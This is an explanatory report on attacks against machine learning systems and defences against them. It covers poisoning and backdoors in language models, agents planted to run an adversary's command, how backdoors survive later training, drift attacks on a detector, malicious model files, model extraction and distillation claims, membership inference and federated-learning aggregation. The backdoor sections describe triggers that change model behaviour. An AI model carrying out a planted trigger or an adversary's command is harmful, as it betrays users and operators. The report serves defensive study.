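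Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times.

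The planted behaviour was a harmless one, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaves normally otherwise. The researchers could therefore test the models directly after initial training, without fine-tuning them first. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and is high for random words. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough for a successful attack.

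The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If poisoning had required the same share of the data for both models, the adversary would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number also depended on other settings. In one series, it fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate, which determines how far each example moves the parameters. "Near-constant" therefore means that adding clean data made little difference, and 250 documents will not necessarily poison every model.

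Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because their larger training sets offer more places to plant documents while the number required stays about the same. This is convincing for simple behaviour if the documents reach the training data, which the experiment did not test because the researchers inserted them themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a much larger model steal data, because producing gibberish is different from acting with a purpose.

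### Results from 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the main finding for a more complex behaviour, hidden calls to software tools. None of its 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters installed the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success was common only with about 1,000 or more. The amount of clean data again had little effect on whether the backdoor took hold, but clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the behaviour on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

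Hu and colleagues' results suggest that some behaviours need far more poison. They tried to make an agent run a command chosen by the adversary. In one series with a rare trigger, they poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, or about 500,000 documents, and the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had produced gibberish, it did so on 1.4%. The researchers trained only one model at each of the lower poison levels, and the success rate did not fall steadily as the amount of poison decreased, so the exact figures are unreliable. They also trained all their models on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not test whether a larger collection dilutes the poison.

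The 250-document figure may not be constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that, in fine-tuning experiments, doubling the clean data completely eliminated a backdoor, but only when the model processed the whole dataset before each update. With the usual 32 examples per update, part of the backdoor survived. The 250-document figure is reasonable evidence that small amounts of poison matter, but it is not a reliable safety threshold.

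### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A backdoor from a language model's initial training has to survive the later rounds of training before release, and in experiments by Souly and colleagues it often did not. They planted the switch from English to German in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, then trained the model to answer German questions in English, which almost eliminated the backdoor.

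Hu and colleagues found the opposite after putting their models through three rounds of clean training for work as agents. With the trigger that occurs naturally in file paths, the largest model still ran the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The smallest model, which had about a seventh as many parameters, did so on 13.1%.

The results probably differ because the later training taught different things. The first team trained directly against the planted behaviour, as a developer might if they knew what to look for. The second team trained on clean data, as a developer unaware of the backdoor would. This taught the model to use a computer well and to avoid generally harmful answers, but did not correct the specific association that the poison had created.

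A backdoor that seems to have gone may still matter. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training towards answers that people prefer reduced the success of an earlier backdoor to almost zero. However, the backdoor became active when the adversary also poisoned the data for the reward model, which scores answers during that later training. Neither poisoning had a significant effect alone in this setting, so two teams that each test their own stage could both find nothing wrong.

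### Retraining and repeated attempts

An adversary who poisons a model's initial training has to guess how the developers will train it, and may wait months to see the result. Retraining removes much of this uncertainty. For example, if an organisation retrains its mail filter every week, an outsider can send it misleading mail and check after the next update whether the filter treats a test message differently. If it does not, they can change the wording and try again before the following update.

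The organisation may also check a routine update less carefully than the first release. The joint guidance recommends testing a model every time it is updated with new data or user feedback, and handling this feedback as securely as the original training data.

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it many racist and abusive messages, it began to post similar things, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of its worst posts came from a function that made it repeat whatever a user told it to, which required no learning. Experts often cite Tay as an example of poisoning, but the case also involved manipulation of inputs.

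The attacks on Gmail's spam filter targeted labels. Google reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts over the preceding winter to shift the filter by marking huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Each false label looked like ordinary user feedback. Only the volume and coordination were suspicious, and checking labels one by one would not have revealed either.

The third case concerns VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and security companies obtain samples. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of samples from one family of ransomware. According to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, someone had used a program to produce many altered versions and had uploaded them within a short time. Some of the files would not run, yet detection software still assigned them to the family. A company that trained on these labels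 would have taught its detector to recognise broken files as ransomware. Nobody established what the uploader wanted, so the case is better evidence that outsiders can get files into training data than that an attack succeeded.

### A detector that follows its data

Repeated retraining can also move a model gradually, without any single suspicious change. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far this can go for a simple detector. The detector represents each network request as a point and tracks the average of past normal points, called the centre. It accepts a new point within a distance r of the centre and raises an alarm otherwise. After accepting a point, it moves the centre towards it by 1/n of the distance between them, so past points influence the centre for longer when n is large.

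An adversary wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies outside this radius. The best strategy is to send harmless points at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious request. Each of them moves the centre forward by r/n. Normal points continue to arrive around the original centre. If the centre has already moved a distance D, each normal point pulls it back by D/n on average. When a fraction p of all points comes from the adversary, the two effects combine as follows:

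expected change per point = [p × r − (1 − p) × D] ÷ n

The centre stops moving on average when the two terms in the brackets are equal:

D = r × p/(1 − p)

An adversary who supplies 10% of the points can shift the centre by 0.11r, and one who supplies 30% can shift it by 0.43r. If the malicious request lies 1.4r from the original centre, the detector will accept it once the centre has moved 0.4r. On average, the first adversary will never succeed, however long they continue, but the second eventually will. An adversary must supply at least 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, of the points for this request to be accepted. A longer memory slows the movement and reduces random variation around the final position, but does not change that position.

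Normal points protect the detector by pulling its centre back. If all new points come from the adversary and n = 1,000, the centre moves a distance of r after 1,000 points. Kloft and Laskov simulated this situation with real web requests and 20 kinds of attack. The detector started with 250 normal requests, and the adversary never had to replace more than 35% of them before the detector accepted the attack.

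A detector that never discards old data points is much harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the one before. If it starts with 1,000 points, shifting the centre by 3r takes at least 19,000 attack points instead of 3,000. But it also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes, and adapting to them is the reason for updating it.

### When normal points are rejected

The formula p/(1 − p) assumes that the detector always accepts normal points. As the centre moves away, however, the detector may reject some normal points on the far side, which are the ones that would have pulled the centre back the most.

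A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose each point is a single number, and normal points are spread evenly between −r and r. When the centre has moved to D, the detector rejects everything below D − r, which is a share D/2r of the normal points. Those it still accepts have an average of D/2 instead of zero, so they pull the centre back only half as far. The centre now settles where

p × r = (1 − p) × (1 − D/2r) × D/2

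The right side is at most (1 − p) × r/4, which it reaches when D = r. If p is greater than 0.2, the adversary's push is always stronger than the pull of the normal points, so the centre never settles.

| Adversary's share | Shift if all normal points count | Shift if the detector can reject them | Normal points rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05r | 0.11r | 6% |
| 10% | 0.11r | 0.25r | 13% |
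| 15% | 0.18r | 0.46r | 23% |
| 30% | 0.43r | No limit | All, eventually |

The exact values depend on how the normal points are distributed. If they all lie close to the original centre, the centre can move some distance before the detector rejects any of them.

The rejected points also produce false alarms, which can reveal the attack. Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector that returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning when the share of false alarms exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1%, the expected shift stays below about 0.12r for an adversary with 10% of the points and 0.44r for one with 30%. The limit restores almost all of the original protection. This defence works only if someone can tell which alarms were false, and an adversary who repeatedly pushes the detector over the limit can keep it from learning about legitimate changes.

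### Provenance records and filters

The joint guidance recommends recording where each piece of data came from and every later change to it in a signed ledger that nobody can edit. It also advises developers to store a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file does. Hashes are effective against someone who buys an expired domain and replaces an image, because the new image doesn't match the recorded code, but they cannot help if the image was already malicious when the curator recorded its hash.

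Provenance records are most useful once somebody has found a poisoned example. The organisation can look up which sender or employee supplied it, find everything else from that source and see which model versions were trained on that data. Without such records, it might have to discard the whole archive.

Filters are meant to detect poisoned examples before training. Models often learn these examples more easily than clean ones, so one method flags examples on which the model's error is unusually low. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that some clean examples also have a low error, and that no fixed threshold separates the two groups precisely. Making the filter stricter removes more of the poison but also discards more useful data.

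If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack, a filter that removes 90% of them forces the adversary to plant about 2,500. The attack then takes more work and is easier to notice, which may be enough protection against a lone spammer but is weak protection against an organisation that can publish thousands of pages. For data from the open web, the guidance suggests using an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. This also makes poisoning harder, but the developer loses legitimate material that appears in only one place.

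The guidance also recommends adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison, provided that there are few poisoned examples. It appeared five months before the experiments by Souly and colleagues, which show that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model despite an enormous amount of clean text. Adding clean data is therefore an unreliable defence against such backdoors. It may still help against other kinds of poisoning, such as attacks on the spam filter, whose word scores depend directly on the share of emails that contain a word.

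### Delays, fixed tests and rollback

Holding back new data gives people time to discover a problem before the model is trained on it. Wikipedia's editors remove much vandalism on their own, so the guidance recommends freezing pages for review before each public copy, or varying the order in which the copies are made. The organisation with the spam filter could similarly keep new mail out of training for two weeks, which would probably have exposed a sudden campaign like the ones against Gmail. However, this would also delay training on genuine new spam by two weeks. A delay also doesn't stop poisoned data that looks harmless to reviewers, such as the edge points sent to the drifting detector.

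Comparing every version of a detector with the original data, and with a fixed collection of known attacks, would reveal slow changes that are hard to see from one version to the next. According to the guidance, gradual changes in a model's performance more likely reflect natural drift, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. An organisation that relied on this rule would overlook a patient adversary, though it may hold for careless ones. If an adversary moves the detector's centre by 0.01r a week, each new version looks almost identical to the last, yet after 40 weeks the centre has moved 0.4r.

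The test set has to come from a source that the adversary cannot influence, and developers must never train on it. It also becomes outdated, so the organisation can keep the old set for comparison and add a newer one that trusted employees have checked. Neither set is likely to reveal a backdoor, because the testers do not know the trigger.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. For the spam filter, restoring an old file of word scores is quick, but choosing the right file is harder. If the poison entered six weeks ago, last week's version is affected too, so the organisation needs a series of old versions and provenance records that link each one to its data. It must also remove the poison from the archive, or the next retraining will poison the model again.

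A backdoor from a large language model's initial training may be present in every version the developer has kept. Retraining from scratch would be extremely expensive, and further training on clean data may only appear to remove the backdoor. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to limit what an agent can do, for example by requiring a person's approval for risky commands, than to guarantee clean data.

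## The learning algorithm and the trained model

People who talk about attacks on "the algorithm" may mean any of four parts of an AI system: the learning procedure (in the spam filter, the method of scoring words), its code and settings (the training program and its preset value for rare words), the trained parameters (the word scores), or the inference procedure and its settings (the calculation and thresholds that label a new email).

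| Part | Change it | Copy it | Infer something from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning procedure | Publish a flawed method that developers adopt; needs no access to the system | Read the published description, or steal internal documents | Guess the method from the model's typical errors; needs query access |
| Code and settings | Edit the program, a library or a setting; needs an account on the training machines or a role in supplying the software | Steal the files; needs permission to read them | Work out settings such as a network's size; needs query access |
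| Trained parameters | Overwrite the model file or supply a bad model; needs write access or a supplier's role | Download the file; needs access to a server or device that holds it | Build a similar model, or test whether a record was in the training data; needs query access |
| Inference procedure and settings | Move a threshold or replace the program; needs an administrator's access | Steal the program and its configuration | Find a threshold by sending a series of similar inputs; needs query access |

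Any customer of an online service has query access. Changing one of these parts usually takes an insider, an intruder or a supplier.

### Code, randomness and settings

Someone who controls the training program can plant a backdoor without poisoning the training archive. The program could add its own examples during the run and leave the archive unchanged, so inspecting the archive would not reveal them. Vassilev and colleagues consider this attack a particular concern when a company outsources training to a firm with more computing power.

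An adversary can manipulate the randomness used in training, even when every training example is genuine and correctly labelled. Many neural networks are trained with dropout, in which the program switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on a few of them. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates this selection to make the finished model perform worse on classes the adversary has chosen.

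Such interference is hard to prove because training results also vary without it. McGraw and colleagues observe that repeating a run on another graphics processor, even one with the same specification, can give dramatically different results. A team that gets a worse model than last time can therefore attribute the difference to normal variation. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that developers might adapt methods for verifying cryptographic software, but they expect the randomness of training to make this difficult.

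An insider can attack less noticeably by changing the system's settings. If an administrator lowers the spam filter's preset value for rare words, all of those words look more legitimate, which helps a spammer who fills messages with them. The change is a single number in a configuration file. McGraw and colleagues think hard-to-detect changes of this kind would make an ideal insider attack, and they recommend locking the settings and recording why developers chose them.

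The organisation could also have a second administrator repeat the training on a separate machine. The spam filter only counts words, so the two files of scores should match exactly. For a large neural network, repeating the training would be expensive, and some differences would be normal.

### Models from other people

Developers of generative systems commonly build on a model that another organisation has trained. That organisation controlled the data, code, settings and parameters, and could have planted behaviour through any of them. An intermediary can also plant behaviour by altering a published model and republishing it. In one attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the adversary derives a suitable trigger from a trained network and retrains the network on outside data containing that trigger, without needing the original training data.

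Fine-tuning the model on clean data may not remove a planted backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training, as they did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. As with training data, a matching hash does not prove that the supplier was honest.

Attackers can also exploit quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32, so that the model can run on smaller machines. Suppose a simple filter blocks an email when its total score is above 1, and three words contribute 0.4 each. The total is 1.2, so the filter blocks the email. If a crude conversion rounds the weights to whole numbers, each becomes 0 and the email gets through. Real conversions are much finer, but *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites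 several studies in which such rounding triggers planted behaviour. A company that tests only the full-precision model can therefore miss behaviour that appears in the converted model it installs.

Vassilev and colleagues mention research on finding backdoors by examining a network's internal features. In the meantime, they advise developers to treat a model as an untrusted component and limit the harm its outputs can do.

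### Model files that run code

An attacker can also use a model file to compromise the computer that opens it. Many developers share models as pickle files, a Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding stored objects, and these can include arbitrary code that runs when the file loads, even if the model's parameters are sound.

Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024, researchers found more than 100 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, containing malware that exploited this weakness. Protective measures followed, but in early 2025 researchers were still finding malicious models that used the same method. Smith and Ingram attribute this partly to a shortage of alternative formats and partly to developers who care more about performance than security. They do not establish how many people loaded the files or what the attackers gained.

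Newer software does not always solve the problem. Keras, a library for building neural networks, added a safe mode that blocks hidden code in one type of custom layer. According to Smith and Ingram, Keras could still load files in an older format without that protection, so that old models would keep working.

Planted behaviour and malicious code require different checks. A malware scanner won't find a backdoor that consists only of ordinary-looking parameters. Testing the model's answers won't reveal malicious code, and loading the file for the test may run it. Smith and Ingram therefore recommend testing new models in an isolated environment, checking signatures and enforcing the library's safe loading options. NIST's taxonomy has no entry for malicious code in model files. Kiribuchi and colleagues list it separately as code injection, which is better because an analyst might otherwise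 assume that somebody else has covered it.

The software used for training carries the same risk. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the public Python package index. It had the same name as a legitimate component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and the installer gave the public index priority. Smith and Ingram report that the package collected usernames, network addresses and files from users' home directories. This was an attack through the system, as the attacker apparently wanted the data on developers' machines. But malicious code on those machines might also have altered the models the developers were training.

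### Settings changed after evaluation

Suppose a spammer steals an administrator's login and raises the spam filter's upper limit for ham from 0.15 to 0.85. An email scoring 0.8, which the filter would have labelled unsure before, now counts as ham. No word score has changed, so checking the model file against its recorded hash would not reveal the change.

For a language model, a comparable setting is temperature, which controls the randomness of the output. An evaluation covers only one combination of parameters and settings, so the organisation should store the two together, send an alert when either changes, and repeat the evaluation before accepting the change.

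Deciding whether to show confidence scores is harder. McGraw and colleagues point out that these scores help an adversary adjust an input until the system fails, but without them, legitimate users cannot tell a confident answer from a guess.

### Learning a copy through queries

Model extraction is easiest to understand with a linear classifier. Suppose an online service computes a score from two features:

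score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Suppose a classifier returns the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. An outsider submits an input with both features at zero and gets 0.3, so b is 0.3. Setting only the first feature to 1 gives 0.8, so w₁ is 0.5. Setting only the second to 1 gives 0.1, so w₂ is −0.2. The outsider now has the entire model after three queries. A classifier of this form with 1,000 features would take 1,001 queries. If the service returned only a label, the outsider would need more queries to find where the label changes.

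Neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. Vassilev and colleagues cite results showing that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even finding a functionally equivalent network is computationally prohibitive in the worst case. An adversary rarely needs an exact or equivalent copy, and can often collect many inputs and outputs and train a new model that gives similar answers. Researchers have also used queries to recover the width of the internal layers of commercial language models, along with one layer of parameters, up to certain symmetries.

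Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and it is a normal way for a company to make a smaller version of its own model. It becomes an extraction attack when a competitor does it without permission. The new model has its own parameters rather than a copy of the original's, and it may have a different structure and lack some of the original's abilities.

### Developers' claims of large-scale copying

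Anthropic has published several accusations of this kind, based on its own records. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives separate figures for the February campaigns that MITRE later included in its catalogue. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports much higher figures from Anthropic's September report.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
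|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Also accused |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in June and July |

In between, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges from April to June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two totals cannot be added.

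The September report claims that Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that Anthropic relied on this shared instruction to attribute the accounts to one campaign. Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed those customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Genuine customer requests are probably harder to recognise as copying because they lack the repetition that makes artificial requests detectable.

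These are one company's claims about its competitors, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind them. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for controls on chip exports. The number of exchanges measures how much material the accused companies collected, but not how much that material improved their models.

US agencies have made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. This adds weight to the general charge, but some of its details are doubtful. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so it could have contributed only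 to later versions, if at all. China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Limiting queries per account is a weak defence against an adversary with many accounts. Infobae reports that Alibaba's alleged activity peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. With a limit of 100 a day, the same volume would have required about 30,000 accounts. In February, Anthropic described a single reseller network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

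Providers can also look for coordinated behaviour. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits. The agencies also recommend giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers or a weaker model without telling them. This would make the copied material less useful, but a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why. Tom's Hardware reports that some copiers buy records of other people's conversations with the model, which monitoring misses.

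### Stolen parameters and later attacks

An adversary who steals the parameter file gets the original model and no longer has to query the service. Stealing the file requires access to a server, backup or device that holds it. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have also extracted neural networks by measuring a processor's electromagnetic emissions, which worked on simple networks, and by exploiting Rowhammer, a hardware fault that lets activity in one part of a memory chip disturb the data next to it.

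Someone who steals the model file can run the model without the provider's filters, account checks or logs. They can also fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The provider cannot recall the stolen file, though it can suspend an account used to copy the model through queries.

Extraction is often a step towards another attack. Someone who has built a copy of the spam filter can try thousands of wordings on it and send only the one that works, so the organisation never sees the failed attempts. An adversary who has the parameters of a neural network can also compute gradients. Preventing extraction therefore makes some evasion attacks harder, although an adversary may still succeed with an independently trained substitute.

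### Membership inference

A model can reveal whether a particular record was in its training data. For example, if everyone in the data took part in a study of a rare disease, an adversary who already has a person's medical record could learn that the person was in the study.

The simplest test uses the model's loss, a measure of its error on one example. For a classifier, a common choice is

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the correct label)

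Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the model was trained on it. The loss-threshold test classifies a record as training data if its loss is below a fixed value. Vassilev and colleagues describe a widely used version that sets this value at the average loss of the training examples.

Suppose a hospital's model produces these results for eight patients:

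| Patient | In the training data? | Probability of correct label | Loss | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.98 | 0.02 | Member |
| B | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | Member |
| C | Yes | 0.90 | 0.11 | Member |
| D | Yes | 0.60 | 0.51 | Not a member |
| E | No | 0.92 | 0.08 | Member |
| F | No | 0.80 | 0.22 | Not a member |
| G | No | 0.70 | 0.36 | Not a member |
| H | No | 0.40 | 0.92 | Not a member |

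The average loss of the four training records is about 0.17. With this threshold, the test classifies six of the eight patients correctly. It misses D, whose case was hard to predict even after training, and wrongly includes E, whose case was easy.

A test with the same error rates would be much less useful in a large population where few people were in the training data. If 100 of a city's 10,000 patients were in the training data, the test would correctly identify 75 of them and wrongly include 2,475 others. Only about 3% of the people it classified as members would be members. An adversary who wants to expose individuals therefore needs a test with very few false positives.

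More elaborate tests adjust for how difficult each record is. The adversary trains other models on similar data, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. This could avoid wrongly identifying patient E's record as training data, because models trained without it would also perform well on it. However, this method requires suitable data and much more computing power.

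Differential privacy limits membership inference by adding a controlled amount of randomness during training. Its basic form ensures that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where developers choose ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but usually makes a model less accurate, so developers often choose larger values. Vassilev and colleagues give an ε of 19.61 for the 2020 US census. Under the basic definition, that would allow a factor of more than 300 million, so the formal guarantee alone provides little assurance. The actual leakage may be much smaller, and they recommend measuring it by attacking the system. Differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction because it protects the training records, not the model.

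### Whether data are the greater risk

McGraw and colleagues claim that the learning algorithm "presents far less of a security risk than the data" used to train, test and operate a system. There is a good case for this. A stranger can send the spam filter an email but cannot edit its training program. Many learning procedures are public, so there is often nothing to steal. Changing the published method would also not change copies already in use. Only two of McGraw and colleagues' top ten risks refer to the learning algorithm: manipulation of systems that keep learning during use, and results that nobody can reproduce. The incidents with Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal all involved data from outsiders.

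The claim is weaker when people apply it to everything they call the algorithm. McGraw and colleagues apply it only to the learning algorithm and count model parameters as data, so by their definition a stolen parameter file is a data risk. This is consistent, but a manager could wrongly conclude that the training archive needs strict protection and the finished model does not. For a company that has spent heavily on training, the parameters may be the most valuable thing an intruder could take, and protecting the training data would not prevent their theft.

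A company that downloads its model may have no training data to inspect, and the supplier has already made every choice that could affect the model's behaviour. Smith and Ingram argue that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on its learning, provided that the adversary has the necessary access. A model file that contains malicious code can provide that access, and may let the adversary reach the company's data from the machine that loads it.

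The claim therefore holds for the spam filter, which the organisation trains itself on mail from strangers. The analyst should start with the archive and the staff reports. If the organisation replaced the filter with a language model from a public site, the analyst should start with the model file and check who published it, whether it can run code, and what the computer that opens it can access.

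## Communication channels

A communication channel is any path that carries data, commands, updates or credentials between components, or between the system and the outside world. It may be a cable, a radio link, a shared folder or an internet connection. The spam filter uses one channel to send each label to the mailbox and another to receive software updates.

An adversary who attacks a channel interferes with a legitimate sender's messages or impersonates that sender. A legitimate sender can also do harm without attacking the channel, by sending something harmful over it. A spammer is a legitimate sender in this sense, because the mail server accepts messages from anyone. Encryption hides a message from eavesdroppers, and a digital signature shows who sent it and whether anyone has changed it since, but neither protects against harmful content written by a legitimate sender.

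| Channel | What it carries | Attack on the channel | Attack by a legitimate sender, or through one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor to model | Images, distances, network events | Change the readings on their way to the model | Put stickers on a sign, which the camera then records accurately |
| User to service | Prompts and answers | Read an employee's prompts in transit | Send queries in order to copy the model |
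| Model to actuator or decision-maker | Labels, scores, braking commands | Replace the answer before it arrives | Poison the model so that it produces a wrong answer |
| Training site to deployed copies | Parameters, settings, software | Replace the model file during download | Release a model with a backdoor |
| Client to aggregator | Updates to a shared model | Forge another client's update | Send a poisoned update from a registered client |
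| Model to tool | Tool descriptions, requests, results | Redirect requests to a different server | Write malicious instructions into a tool's description |
| Agent to agent | Tasks and results | Impersonate a trusted agent | Get an agent to pass on instructions from a stranger's email |

### Interference with messages

An adversary who can read a channel learns whatever passes along it. If the channel connects users to an AI service, the adversary can also record the inputs and outputs and use them to train a copy of the model. The eavesdropper need not send any queries, so a limit on queries per account would not stop them. Encrypting the channel would stop them, but McGraw and colleagues point out that people who use a remote model still expose their interests, and possibly their inputs, to its owner.

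Altering a message is especially dangerous when the message is a model's output, because the change is hard to detect. If an intruder changes a loan applicant's risk score from 0.62 to 0.41, the bank's staff cannot check the new score by hand the way an accountant can check an invoice total by adding up the items. The bank uses a model because no simple calculation would give the answer. McGraw and colleagues consider interception between the model and the receiver probably the most common way to attack an output directly, and they warn that even a brief or partial interception can destroy trust in the system.

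The bank could expose the change by running the model again on the same application, if it had kept the input, the model version and the settings, and if the model always gave the same output for the same input. A language model with random settings may give a different answer the second time even without tampering. A more reliable method is for the scoring program to sign each score together with the application's number. The loan software can then reject any score that doesn't match its signature, although an intruder inside the scoring program could still sign false scores.

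Delay can do harm even if every message is genuine and arrives unchanged. McGraw and colleagues advise designers to assume that an attacker can easily control network lag. If the lidar on a car travelling at 20 metres per second detects a pedestrian 30 metres ahead but the reading arrives half a second late, the pedestrian is by then only 20 metres away. Delaying one sensor can also make it disagree with another. If only the lidar is delayed, by 0.2 seconds, it and the camera place the same stationary object 4 metres apart, and the software may treat it as two objects or discard one of the readings. Slowing a model with queries that take a lot of computation requires unusual inputs, but delaying the channel works with ordinary ones. Signed timestamps let the software detect an old reading, but it still needs a way to operate without a current one.

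In a replay attack, the adversary records a genuine message and sends it again later. The message could be an old version of a model, with weaknesses the developer has since fixed. The developer's signature on the old file is still valid, and users may not notice the change because the old model's answers are plausible. Devices can refuse any file with a lower version number than the one they have, but the developer then needs a special procedure to return to an earlier version after a poisoning attack.

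Blocking a channel can stop a service completely. McGraw and colleagues warn that an organisation that relies entirely on an AI system may be unable to recover when it fails, even if all the data are still there. An adversary can also block only some messages. If spam reports from staff never reach the collection program, the filter's next version is trained on an archive in which those emails still count as legitimate.

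Impersonation is a particular problem for language models that use tools, because they choose tools largely by name and description, which an impostor can copy.

### Learning from clients' updates

In federated learning, a central server, the aggregator, sends the current model to clients, which are often phones, or organisations such as hospitals that don't want to share their records. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is a list of proposed changes to the parameters. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the model and begins another round.

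The raw data stay with the clients, which helps protect privacy but leaves the server with no copy to inspect for poisoning. Each client therefore supplies data and performs part of the training. An adversary who controls a registered client does not need to prepare misleading examples, because they can send the server any numbers under the client's valid signature.

The usual way to combine updates is to take their mean. Suppose ten clients propose a change to one parameter. Nine send 1.0 and one sends 101:

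mean = (9 × 1.0 + 101) ÷ 10 = 11.0

A single client has made the change eleven times as large. If it can predict what the others will send, it can choose the result. To make the mean equal to m, it sends 10m − 9, so for a change of −5 it would send −59.

To find the median, the server sorts the updates by size and takes the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the number of updates is even. In this example, both middle values are 1.0, so the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the adversary sent a value of one million.

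### Where the median fails

Honest clients rarely send such similar values, because they have different data. Suppose seven honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and an adversary controls the other three.

| Value sent by each of the adversary's three clients | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| 101 | 31.0 | 1.15 |

The median limits the adversary's influence, since no value the adversary sends can push it above 1.15. But the adversary reaches that limit by sending 1.3, which an honest client also sent, so a search for extreme values would not detect the attack. The median also does slightly worse than the mean against this attack.

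A shift of 0.15 in one parameter may not matter, but a large model has millions of parameters and training takes many rounds, so an adversary can shift many parameters a little at a time. Honest clients partly correct a general shift when they train the shifted model on their own data in the next round, but they may not correct a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in that data.

The median also depends on an honest majority. An adversary who registers enough fake devices to control six of ten clients can set the result. Blocking channels can have a similar effect. Suppose three adversarial clients send 101 and the adversary blocks four honest updates, leaving 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The two middle values are then 1.1 and 101, so the median jumps to about 51. The server should therefore refuse to complete a round if too many expected updates are missing.

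Robust averaging can disadvantage honest clients with unusual data. In a keyboard app that predicts the next word, for example, eight of ten phones might belong to people who write only English, and these phones propose no change to a parameter that helps predict Welsh. The other two belong to Welsh speakers and propose a change of 5.0. The mean change is 1.0, but the median is zero and will be zero in every later round too. A server that uses the median to protect the model therefore ignores the Welsh speakers, whose data the model lacked.

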